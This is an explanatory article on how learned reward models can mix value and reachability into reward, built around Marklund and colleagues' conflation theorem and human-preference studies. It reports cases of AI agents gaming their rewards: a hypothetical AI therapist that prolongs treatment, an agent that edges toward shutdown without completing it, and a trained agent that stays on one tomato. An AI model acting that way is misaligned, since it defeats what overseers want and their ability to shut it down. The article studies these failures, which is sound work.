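# Should learned reward models encode what is reachable, or only what is wanted?

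## How do reward, value and reachability differ?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, or agent, to act in an environment such as a video game, a warehouse or a conversation. The agent receives numbers, called rewards, that score how well it is doing, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as it can. For chess, a designer can define the reward as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for clearing a table or answering a question well, so engineers train a second program, a reward model, to estimate the reward from human judgements or from recordings of people at work.

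A reward model is meant to capture what people want, but many also pick up facts about how the environment works, such as how close the agent is to finishing. In everyday speech, "This is a good place to be" can mean either that the place is pleasant or that it is on the way to somewhere pleasant. Reinforcement learning has a separate quantity for each meaning.

### The basic quantities

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (descriptions of the situation at one moment), the actions open to the agent, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The reward function r assigns a number to each state or step; assigning it to states keeps the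 formulas short.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment comes with its states, actions and dynamics, but the designer has to supply the reward. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto say the designer should use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may learn to take them and lose the game. Advice about how to win belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimate. Murphy (2024) gives a similar example from football in *Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent rewarded for contact with the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of playing. Potential-based shaping is an exception, because it adds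 hints to the reward as a bonus for the discounted change in some function of the state, which doesn't change the best policy.

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on. Its return is

G = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value. Since chance can enter through the dynamics or the policy, the same start may lead to different returns, and the value of a state is their average:

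V(s) = expected G, starting in s and following the policy

The action-value Q(s, a) fixes the first move as well: the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The advantage is the gap between the two,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage under a policy is positive when the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state, and it averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The optimal advantage compares each action with the best one available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for anything worse.

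V, Q and A all depend on the dynamics. The reward r does not.

### Value as visits times reward

The return lists rewards in order of time. The same total can be put together place by place. Each time the agent passes through a state, that state's reward enters the sum, scaled down by the discount for that moment. Let M(s, s′) be the expected number of visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in s, with each visit discounted according to how late it comes:

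M(s, s′) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s′ at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × r(s′), summed over all states s′

Peter Dayan introduced M in 1993 as the successor representation, and *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the matching sum for action-values. Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues write in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) that the formula "cleanly factorises" value into information about transitions and information about reward. In Murphy's matrix version, v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r, where T is the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix is M, which depends only on T and γ, and r contains only rewards.

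M encodes what is reachable, and r encodes what is wanted. The entry in M for s′ is zero if the agent can never get there, and it shrinks if the agent arrives late, because of discounting, or arrives only some of the time. The entry also grows with the time the agent spends in s′, so it measures somewhat more than reachability. When either M or r changes, an agent can relearn that one and keep the other, as *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) observes. Successor features extend the idea from counting visits to predicting the features of the states the agent will visit.

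### The door and the treasure

An agent stands at a door that leads to a passage, which leads to a treasure. The treasure has a reward of 10, and the door and passage each have a reward of 0. The agent moves forward one state per step. After the treasure, it enters a final state that leads only to itself and has a reward of 0, which represents the end of the episode. The treasure is two steps from the door, so with γ = 0.9 the door's value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, even though its reward is 0.

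Now someone bricks up the passage just behind the door. The agent pushes forward and stays where it is.

| State | Reward | Visits from the door, passage open | Visits × reward | Visits from the door, passage bricked up | Visits × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Passage | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treasure | 10 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the end | 0 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
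| Total | | 10 | **8.1** | 10 | **0** |

The door's value has dropped from 8.1 to 0, and every entry in the reward column is what it was. The treasure is as desirable as ever. It has merely become impossible to get. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in both cases, so the wall has only moved them from one state to another. (Sutton and Barto pay each reward on the step into a state, which would put the door at 9 instead of 8.1. Nothing else in the argument changes.)

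We can therefore test any number presented as a reward by changing the dynamics and asking whether the number should change. When a wall goes up, a measure of what people want should stay the same unless they care about the wall itself. Values, action-values and advantages should change, because they all depend on what is reachable. For example, while the passage is open, walking on from the door has an action-value of 8.1 and waiting one step first has 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so waiting has an advantage of −0.81. When a brick wall blocks the passage, both actions are worth 0, so the advantage of waiting is also 0.

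Smaller changes to the building also change the door's value. If the passage is one step longer, the value falls to 7.29. If the passage keeps its original length but the floor gives way half the time, ending the episode with nothing, the value falls to 4.05. If the треasure behind that bad floor is worth 20, the value is 8.1 again. Because value multiplies the reward by a factor for how reachable it is, someone who sees only the 8.1 cannot tell a modest prize at the end of a sound passage from a large one behind a dangerous floor.

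The discount factor γ determines how much of the building affects the value. At γ = 0 the agent ignores the future, and the door's value equals its reward. At γ = 1 the door's value is 10, the same as the treasure's, because value then depends on whether the agent will reach the treasure, not on when. Murphy illustrates the practical effect with a short row of cells that has a goal at one end. With γ = 1 every move looks equally good because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so it has no reason to set off now. With γ = 0.9 it takes the shortest path.

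The split into M and r is exact only for a fixed policy. An agent following the best policy walks down the passage because the treasure is worth 10. If the treasure were worth −10, the agent would stay at the door and its visits would change. So under the best policy, M depends on the reward as well as the dynamics. But r does not depend on the dynamics, so bricking up the passage may change the best policy but gives no reason to change r.

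In Sutton and Barto's golf example, value depends only on reachability. Each stroke has a reward of −1 wherever the ball lies, and the value of a position is minus the number of strokes the player still needs. For a player who uses only a putter, the value is −1 on the green, −6 at the tee and minus infinity in a sand trap, because no putt gets out of the sand. If the player can also use a driver, these values improve, but the reward for each stroke is still −1. The number of strokes needed is a temporal distance, which is the number of steps from one state to another under a given policy.

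### Learning a reward from comparisons

In golf and in the house with the treasure, the reward is known. For tasks where it is not, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a neural network can learn one from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. The agent acts for a while, and a person watches two clips of it, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, or declares a tie, or says that the two do not compare, in which case the pair is left out of the data. The network assigns an estimated reward to each step in a clip. Adding these up over the clip gives what Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the partial return: the sum of rewards inside the segment, ignoring what follows it. If R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns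 of the two clips, the model predicts

P(the person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the logistic function. Equal partial returns give a prediction of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training lowers the penalty −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so a confident wrong prediction receives a far larger penalty than an uncertain one. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the estimated rewards and produces new clips for people to judge.

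Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried, with a typical comparison taking three to five seconds. On some tasks, agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback may supply a better-shaped reward, one that gives the agent more guidance on the way to the goal. If so, the network had learned something beyond the true reward that helped the agents.

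Reward models for chatbots mostly use the same formula, with whole answers in place of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction as a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score would not change them.

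The formula's weak point is its assumption that people judge a clip by what happens inside it. Knox and colleagues object that this ignores the values of the states in which the clip starts and ends. In the house example, take two clips of equal length, one where the agent walks up to the door and one where it walks up to a blank wall. Neither contains any reward, so with the true rewards the formula predicts an even split. But a person who knows about the treasure will nearly always pick the door, say 19 times out of 20. To match those answers, the network has to score the door clip about 2.9 higher, most naturally by assigning the 2.9 to the door. If the passage is then bricked up, the door still looks the same, so the network's estimate stays at 2.9, which is now wrong both as a reward and as a value.

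### Two forms of the confusion

The door's 2.9 rewards the agent for being where it can reach wanted things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes this as conflating reward with value, or instrumental goals (things wanted because they lead to others) with terminal goals (things wanted for themselves). In the formula, this means that some of V has been included in r. In the paper's example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same either way, so an assistant that simply credits vegetables with the reward will keep serving them even if she dislikes them.

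A learned reward can also go wrong by treating what is easy or common to reach as what is wanted, which puts M in the place of r. Suppose a program watches the people in the house to infer what they want. The passage is bricked up the whole time, and they finish every day in the kitchen, where there are biscuits worth 2. They would behave the same way whether the treasure was worth 10 or 0, because nobody can get to it. Yu and colleagues note that this kind of inference is generally ill-posed, because several different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, so a method needs a further assumption to choose among them. If it assumes that people go most often to what they like best, it will give the kitchen the highest reward and the treasure none. An agent trained on that reward will keep going to the kitchen even after somebody has cleared the passage.

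## How much confusion of reward with value does it take to do harm?

In some environments, mixing a little value into a learned reward can do harm, even though it rewards the agent for being in places that people regard as promising, and those places usually lie on the way to what people want. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example of only three states. In one version, a learned reward that is 93% true reward and 7% value moves the agent from the best possible policy to the worst.

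### A measure of conflation

Write r for the true reward, V\* for the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ for the learned reward. In the definition that Marklund and colleagues give, r̂ conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the learned reward is value and nothing else. The constants c and k are there because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to every reward, doesn't change which policies are better than which. The definition leaves out cases where V\* is itself just a rescaled or shifted copy of r, since confusing the two would then make no difference.

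V\* differs slightly from the discounted value of the previous section. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. Because an undiscounted sum of rewards would usually grow for ever, they subtract the best policy's average, r\*, from the reward at every step before adding up. The resulting "relative value" measures how much more total reward an agent collects by starting in one state instead of another.

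### Three states

The example has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In each state the agent can move or stay. A move from the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A move from the instrumental state always reaches the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, both actions return the agent to the common state. A mountaineer goes through a similar cycle when she waits in the valley for good weather, spends a miserable night at the high camp, briefly reaches the summit and returns to the valley.

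Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The right policy is always to move. A round trip then lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others, and it collects 20 − 1 = 19. So

r\* = 19 / 102 ≈ 0.186 per step

An agent that stays in the common state earns 0. An agent that goes to the instrumental state and stays there earns −1 a step, the lowest average any policy can have. Marklund and colleagues call that outcome severe misalignment.

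Now suppose the learned reward is right about the common state and the terminal goal but gives the instrumental state some other number, x. Staying there earns x per step, and the round trip earns (x + 20)/102. Staying is better when

x > (x + 20)/102, which means x > 20/101 ≈ 0.198

A learned reward of 0.2, a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal, is enough to keep the agent in a state whose true reward is −1.

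The next step is to find the β that produces such an x, and for that we need the relative values. Under the best policy, each step in the common state gives up the average of 0.186 in return for a 1% chance of reaching the instrumental state. For these to balance, the instrumental state must be worth 0.186/0.01 ≈ 18.63 more than the common state. At the terminal goal the agent collects 20, less the average of 0.186, and is then back in the common state, so the goal is worth about 19.81 more. With the common state set to 0, the mixture gives

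instrumental state: (1 − β)(−1) + 18.63β = −1 + 19.63β

terminal goal: (1 − β)(20) + 19.81β = 20 − 0.19β

The goal's learned reward hardly changes, so the threshold stays at about 0.198. Solving −1 + 19.63β > 0.198 gives β > 0.061.

| | True reward | Relative value | Learned reward, β = 0.05 | Learned reward, β = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental state | −1 | 18.63 | −0.02 | 0.37 |
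| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.99 | 19.99 |
| Learned reward per step, round trip | | | **0.20** | 0.20 |
| Learned reward per step, staying at the instrumental state | | | −0.02 | **0.37** |
| True reward per step of the agent's choice | | | 0.19 | −1 |

The agent behaves perfectly up to the threshold and as badly as it can just past it. This failure is hard to predict from the learned rewards, because at β = 0.07 the learned reward for the terminal goal is still more than fifty times that for the instrumental state.

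### Theorem 1

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises the learned reward will earn a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

By the theorem, any degree of conflation is disastrous in some sufficiently harsh environment, but not every trace of value does harm in every environment. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, for example, any β below 0.061 is harmless.

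For large M and small ε, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. The instrumental state's value is about M, so a β of about 1/M cancels its cost of 1. The round trip earns about εM per step, and a further ε of conflation is enough to beat that. Marklund and colleagues draw the example for M = 3 and 20 with ε = 1/5 and 1/15. The same calculation as above gives the thresholds for those cases and for two harsher ones:

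| M | ε | True reward per step, right policy | β above which the agent stays at the instrumental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1/15 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1/5 | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1/100 | 0.19 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

In the mildest of these environments the learned reward has to be mostly value before anything goes wrong. In the harshest, a fifth of one per cent will do. (The bounds in the published proof are much more cautious. For β = 0.1 they require M above 900 and ε below 0.033, although M = 20 and ε = 0.01 already suffice.)

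When reward and value are completely conflated (β = 1), almost any environment in which M exceeds 1 is enough to do harm. With ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 leads to the worst outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method can learn exactly this conflated reward from comparisons of single steps if people judge each step by where it leads. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people do judge steps this way.

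### The picture behind the theorem

Over a long run, every policy divides the agent's time among the three states. We can plot each division as a point in a triangle with the common state at the bottom left, the instrumental state at the bottom right and the terminal goal at the top. A point near a corner means the agent spends a lot of its time in that corner's state.

Most points in the triangle are divisions of time that no policy can achieve. Each visit to the top state requires about 100 steps in the common state, so the achievable divisions form a thin sliver along the bottom edge. Two of the sliver's three corners are the bottom corners of the triangle, where the agent stays in one state forever. The third is the round trip, which lies just above the bottom left corner, with 98% of the time in the common state and 1% in each of the others.

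A reward function is an arrow in this picture, and the best policy is the corner of the sliver that lies farthest in the arrow's direction. With M = 20, the true reward points almost straight up, about 2.4 degrees to the left of vertical, so the best policy is the highest corner, the round trip. But the sliver's top edge slopes gently down to the instrumental corner, which lies farther along the arrow once the arrow leans more than half a degree to the right. A turn of about 3 degrees is therefore enough to change the best policy. The arrow for V\* leans 57 degrees to the right, because the instrumental state is nearly as valuable as the goal, so mixing a little V\* into the reward turns the arrow far enough. The theorem needs both a larger M, to bring the true reward's arrow closer to vertical, and a smaller ε, to flatten the sliver.

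### Which environments are sensitive

Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. First, some state has a high reward, but the agent cannot visit it often. Second, another state has a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit it with no limit on how often.

In the three-state example, harm requires both conditions. If the agent could remain at the terminal goal, no β would do harm, because the goal would have the highest reward and the highest value, and so the highest learned reward in any mixture of the two. If the agent could not remain at the instrumental state, it could only collect that state's learned reward by making the round trip, which is what people want.

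The house from the previous section meets the first condition, since the agent can take the treasure only once. It also shows that discounting doesn't remove the problem. At γ = 0.9 the passage next to the treasure has a value of 9 and a true reward of 0, so its learned reward is 9β. An agent that waits there for ever collects 9β/(1 − 0.9) = 90β, while one that walks on collects 9β + 9, so waiting is better once β exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11. At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.01. The size of the treasure doesn't affect either threshold. The high value of the easy state traps the agent, and the harm this does depends on that state's true reward. In the passage that reward is 0, so the agent misses the treasure but doesn't steadily lose reward.

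### A therapist and a shutdown

The first of the paper's two hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, the therapist brings on the thoughts that trigger a compulsion, such as handwashing, and asks the patient to resist it for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer. Suppose engineers learn a reward from professional therapists' choices between transcripts. The learned reward will probably give some credit for resisting for one minute, because that is a step towards a cure. Once cured, the patient leaves and the credit stops. The AI therapist may therefore earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never curing anyone.

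Whether the agent gains by prolonging treatment depends on how soon the next patient arrives. Suppose each session of treatment has a learned reward of x, the cure has a learned reward of M, and g empty sessions pass before the next patient arrives. Prolonging treatment is then better only if x > M/(1 + g). The case is weak for a busy clinic where the next patient walks straight in, because g is 0 and x would have to exceed the reward for the cure itself. With a gap of 100 sessions, x need only exceed M/101, as in the three-state example. The case is convincing if engineers train the agent on one patient at a time, because nothing follows the cure and even a small x can add up to more than M if treatment goes on for long enough.

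Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning provider would notice the endless exercises and correct the reward. They worry that the agent would then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own correction.

The second case is an agent that people want to shut down. A familiar argument is that such an agent will resist because it needs to be running to achieve almost any goal. Marklund and colleagues describe a different reason. Because people want the shutdown, steps towards it have value, and a reward that conflates reward with value gives the agent credit for taking them. The agent can collect that credit only while it is on, so it has a reason to keep moving towards shutdown without completing it.

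The theorem fits this case less well than it first appears. A single reward at the moment of shutdown has no effect on an average over endless time, so representing a lasting wish that the agent be off requires a high reward for the off state at every step. But the agent can then stay in the wanted state for ever, so the first condition fails and even an agent with a conflated reward will shut down. The argument works if rewards stop when the agent switches off, as they do in training runs that end at that point. The calculation for the house then applies, with shutdown in place of the treasure.

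When rewards stop at the end of a run, the constant k in the definition can also do harm. If we add 5 to the true reward for every step in the house until the agent has taken the treasure, waiting at the door is worth 50 and fetching the treasure 21.65, so the agent waits even though β is 0. Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine k, so an agent could linger for this reason alone.

### The older advice against rewarding subgoals

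Sutton and Barto had already warned against rewarding subgoals in the 1998 edition of their textbook. Marklund and colleagues claim as new only the finding that slight confusion of reward with value can be enough to do harm, and the conditions under which it is.

That finding matters to a designer who goes against the advice and adds a bonus for a subgoal, but tries to be cautious by keeping it small relative to the goal's reward. In the three-state example, the bonus should be compared with the roughly 0.2 per step that the agent can earn by pursuing the goal, not with the goal's reward of 20. To choose a safe bonus, the designer would therefore need to know how often the agent can reach the goal, which is a fact about the dynamics. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem for a bonus of any size because of the form the bonus takes.

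The advice is also harder to follow with a learned reward. A programmer can leave captures out of a chess program's reward, but a reward learned from human choices can include such subgoals without anyone deciding to put them in.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 covers one three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in larger environments that meet their two conditions, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also don't estimate β for any trained reward model, so the 0.061 can't yet be compared with a measured value. Their closest evidence from a trained agent is one that stops at the top of a ladder in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

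They also concede that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V\*. This assumption matters little with three states, because once scale and shift are set aside, reward functions differ only in their direction as vectors, and the mixture covers every direction between r and V\*. With thousands of states, a learned reward can overrate some promising states and underrate others, and no single β will describe it. The earlier threshold doesn't depend on the mixture assumption. If the other two rewards are right, any learned reward above 0.198 for the instrumental state traps the agent, however the error arose.

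The theorem also assumes that the reward stays fixed while the agent finds the best policy for it. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests that agents should keep learning what people want while they act. He gives the example of King Midas, whose genie could have asked whether the wish for gold extended to food.

### Later work

In their next paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a different problem. They derive a lower bound on how much information a designer must supply for a fixed reward over outcomes to be safe when a very capable agent pursues it. The bound grows as outcomes become harder to attain, because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the environment will allow, and the reward has to identify enough safe ones that at least one turns out to be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million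 chance of being attainable, the reward has to identify about a million safe outcomes. The result depends on the strong assumption that the reward of one outcome (or of one group of similar outcomes) reveals nothing about the reward of another.

In that paper, the learned reward contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward already implies. It therefore cannot be a mixture with V\*, so the result does not extend Theorem 1. If the result's assumptions hold, a learned reward can lead to catastrophe even without any conflation of reward with value.

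*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports a trained agent that behaves much like the one in the three-state example. The agent moves around a small grid and should water all the tomatoes, and the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. A reward model trained on 1,800 comparisons of whole 100-step runs gave a positive reward for every entry into a tomato square, and the agent stayed at a single tomato. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, citing Marklund and colleagues, describe the failure as conflation of instrumental and terminal goals.

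The environment resembles the three-state example, since the agent can earn the true reward for a plant only once but can stay on its square indefinitely. But the error has a different source. A computer generated the preferences from the true reward of each complete run, so nobody's expectations about the future entered the data. The reward model had failed to learn that only the first visit to a plant earns reward.

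## Why do human judgements reflect what people think is reachable, and can the two be separated?

People asked which two-second clip of a robot at work is better will find it hard not to think about what happens next, unlike the computer that supplied the preferences in the tomato experiment. The usual formula for learning rewards doesn't account for these expectations. Two later formulas do, but they differ on whether the expectations have to be right.

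### Three ways to score a clip

Each model gives a clip a score and applies the logistic function to the difference between two clips' scores. Suppose a clip passes through the states s₀ to sₙ. Without discounting, and with each sum running over the steps of the clip, the scores are

partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

cumulative advantage = Σ [Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)]

bootstrapped return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₙ)

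The second score, cumulative advantage, adds up the optimal advantages of the clip's actions, so a clip in which every action is optimal scores 0. Knox and colleagues proposed it as regret, which is the same sum with the sign reversed. In their example, one clip shows a fast car heading for a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows the car escaping a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because no damage has happened yet, while cumulative advantage favours the second.

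If every action has a certain outcome, the values in the middle of the clip cancel out:

cumulative advantage = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀)

This is the reward inside the clip plus the improvement in the agent's prospects.

The third score comes from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Its V has no asterisk because it stands for whatever the person expects to follow the clip, rightly or wrongly. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot looking for treasure on a grid, which can be simplified to a single row of cells numbered 1 to 7. The robot starts in cell 2 and the treasure is in cell 7. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10. Clip A shows one step left, to cell 1. Clip B shows two steps right, to cell 4. Someone who thinks the row ends in walls will see A as a step into a dead end. Someone who thinks the row wraps around,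 so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will see A as bringing the robot within one step of the treasure.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return, person believes in walls | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return, person believes in wrap-around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 95% |
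| Cumulative advantage, person believes in walls | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| Cumulative advantage, person believes in wrap-around | 0 | −3 | 95% |

Partial return predicts that both people will lean towards A because it is shorter. The other two scores, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return, predict the same choices as each other because both clips start in the same cell, but they lead a learner to different conclusions. Suppose the row has walls and the learner knows this, but the person believes it wraps around. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage also assumes that the person knows about the walls, so it can explain the choice of A only by a large reward somewhere on the left. An agent trained on that reward will go to cell 1 and push against the wall. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can instead attribute the person's high expectations for cell 1 to V and leave r unchanged.

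Luck also affects the two scores differently. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery van that can enter a tunnel and come out at a random exit, one of which has a sheep and carries a penalty of 50. A van that enters and gets lucky may end up in a better place than one that drove sensibly. The sensible van scores better on regret and the lucky one scores better on outcomes, and both are reasonable meanings of "better".

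### What people do when they judge

Knox and colleagues compared partial return and regret using preferences from people they recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They taught each person a game in which a van crosses a grid of 10 by 10 cells. A move usually lowers the score by 1 or 2, reaching the destination raises it by 50, and hitting a sheep lowers it by 50. Each person then saw 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips and chose between the clips in each pair. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 people for doing badly on a comprehension test, and another 35 for preferring at some point to hit a sheep rather than avoid one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

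The average penalty, −log P, was 0.693 for a coin flip, 0.620 for the partial return model and 0.573 for the regret model. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 56% for the person's actual answer. The regret model does better than the partial return model, but neither predicts individual answers well.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, letting the weights on the start value, the partial return and the end value vary freely, which lowered the penalty to 0.548. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the end value received 0.94 and the start value −0.53. People therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about everything that happened in it. The fitted start weight is about halfway between the −1 that regret requires and the 0 that bootstrapped return requires, so the data don't favour either.

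The study also couldn't show how people with false beliefs judge, because Knox and colleagues taught everyone how the game works. They tested a version of bootstrapped return on the human data, and regret did as well or better at learning a reward. But that version used the values of the best policy, so it too assumed correct beliefs.

In this study, the reward learned with partial return from the first 1,437 preferences led to a policy far worse than moving at random, while the reward learned with regret led to a nearly perfect one. Knox and colleagues reproduced the failure by removing only the pairs in which a clip finished early. Those pairs determine the constant that a learner can add to every step's reward, which matters in a game that ends at the goal. This explains the failure, which is therefore not evidence that the learned reward included value.

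People can also change how they judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some people each clip's partial return or regret, and trained others to judge by one of the two. Both methods brought people's choices close to the intended preference model. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new game, it failed for one of the two models, perhaps because the task had become too tiring. A designer might therefore keep the usual formula and teach people to ignore what follows a clip. Showing people the scores is impractical, because calculating them requires the reward that the designer is trying to learn.

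Mark Ho and colleagues studied a different kind of feedback, in which people reward or punish a learner as it acts. According to Marklund and colleagues, Ho's 2015 study found that people often respond to how good an action is compared with the best one, rather than to whether it brings an immediate reward. Ho and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2019 paper, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. An agent that treats such feedback as reward may learn to stay in states that are worth nothing. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. The agent can then keep earning 0.5 per round trip by stepping back and forth.

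People's sense of what leads where can also be out of date. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a common way of testing this. Participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, which has changed. In one condition the rewards have been swapped, and in the other the third pictures have been swapped along with their rewards, so each path now leads to the other's ending. Participants then choose between the two starting pictures, which they haven't seen since the change. In both conditions, the starting picture that used to lead to the smaller reward now leads to the larger one.

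Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adjust better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) cites their work as evidence that people have trouble with changed transitions. The pattern fits a person who stores expected visits, M, separately from rewards, r. Such a person can combine a new reward with the old M at once, but an outdated M stays wrong until they have walked the new route. Another possible explanation is that people have a full model of the task but update their knowledge of transitions more slowly than their knowledge of rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes such a learner among its simulations.

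On either explanation, someone who has often walked through the door to the treasure may still prefer clips that end there for some time after the passage is bricked up. These experiments used short sequences of pictures rather than clips of robots, so we can't infer from them how long the lag would last. But they make it risky to rely on the regret model's assumption that a person's understanding of the dynamics is correct.

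### How a learner turns value into reward

Marklund and colleagues work out what the usual formula does when people judge by bootstrapped return. Take the shortest possible clips. Both start in s₀, and one moves to state x while the other moves to state y. If rewards depend only on the state, the person's scores are r(s₀) + V(x) and r(s₀) + V(y). The reward for s₀ cancels, so

P(person prefers the move to x) = logistic(V(x) − V(y))

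The learner assumes partial return and adds up its estimated rewards for the states it sees, including the last one. Here r̂(s₀) cancels, and it predicts

P(person prefers the move to x) = logistic(r̂(x) − r̂(y))

With unlimited data, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real ones. Setting r̂ = V achieves this for every pair at once, so any other best fit must achieve it too. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, which means that r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y) for every pair that people compare. If the comparisons link all the states in a chain, we can add up the differences along it, and

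r̂ = V + a constant

This is the paper's Theorem 2. The learner has recovered the person's value function and treats it as the reward, which is complete conflation.

The derivation does not require V to be correct. In the row of seven cells, a person who believes in wrap-around thinks that cells 1 and 6 are each one step from the treasure. The learned reward encodes this false belief about what is reachable, because the learner will give both cells the same reward even though cell 1 is really the farthest from the treasure.

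With longer clips, more of the true reward enters the person's score, and Marklund and colleagues expect the learner to find some mixture of reward and value, though they don't derive its proportions. In general no reward function will then fit the choices exactly, and the result depends on which pairs people see. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions worth 0 and 0.5. Suppose the clip of the worse action ends in a state valued at 1, and the clip of the better action ends in one valued at −1. People will prefer the first clip about 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the learner will rate the worse action higher, even when the person's values are accurate.

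### Fitting reward and value together

The remedy that Marklund and Van Roy propose is to estimate two functions instead of one. For clips h and h′, the learner predicts

P(person prefers h) = logistic([Σ r + V(last state)] for h − [Σ r + V(last state)] for h′)

and adjusts r and V together to lower the usual penalty. The agent then trains on r alone. The two functions can be told apart because r counts at every step of a clip while V counts once, at the end. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels and only the rewards can explain the choice.

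Marklund and Van Roy justify this with two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences between complete futures. The second is that the person judges clips by a single picture of how things will go on. That is, there is some policy and some dynamics, not necessarily the real ones, such that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Their alignment theorem has two parts:

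1. Some pair (r, V) reproduces all the person's choices between clips.
2. In every pair that does so, r ranks complete futures as the person does.

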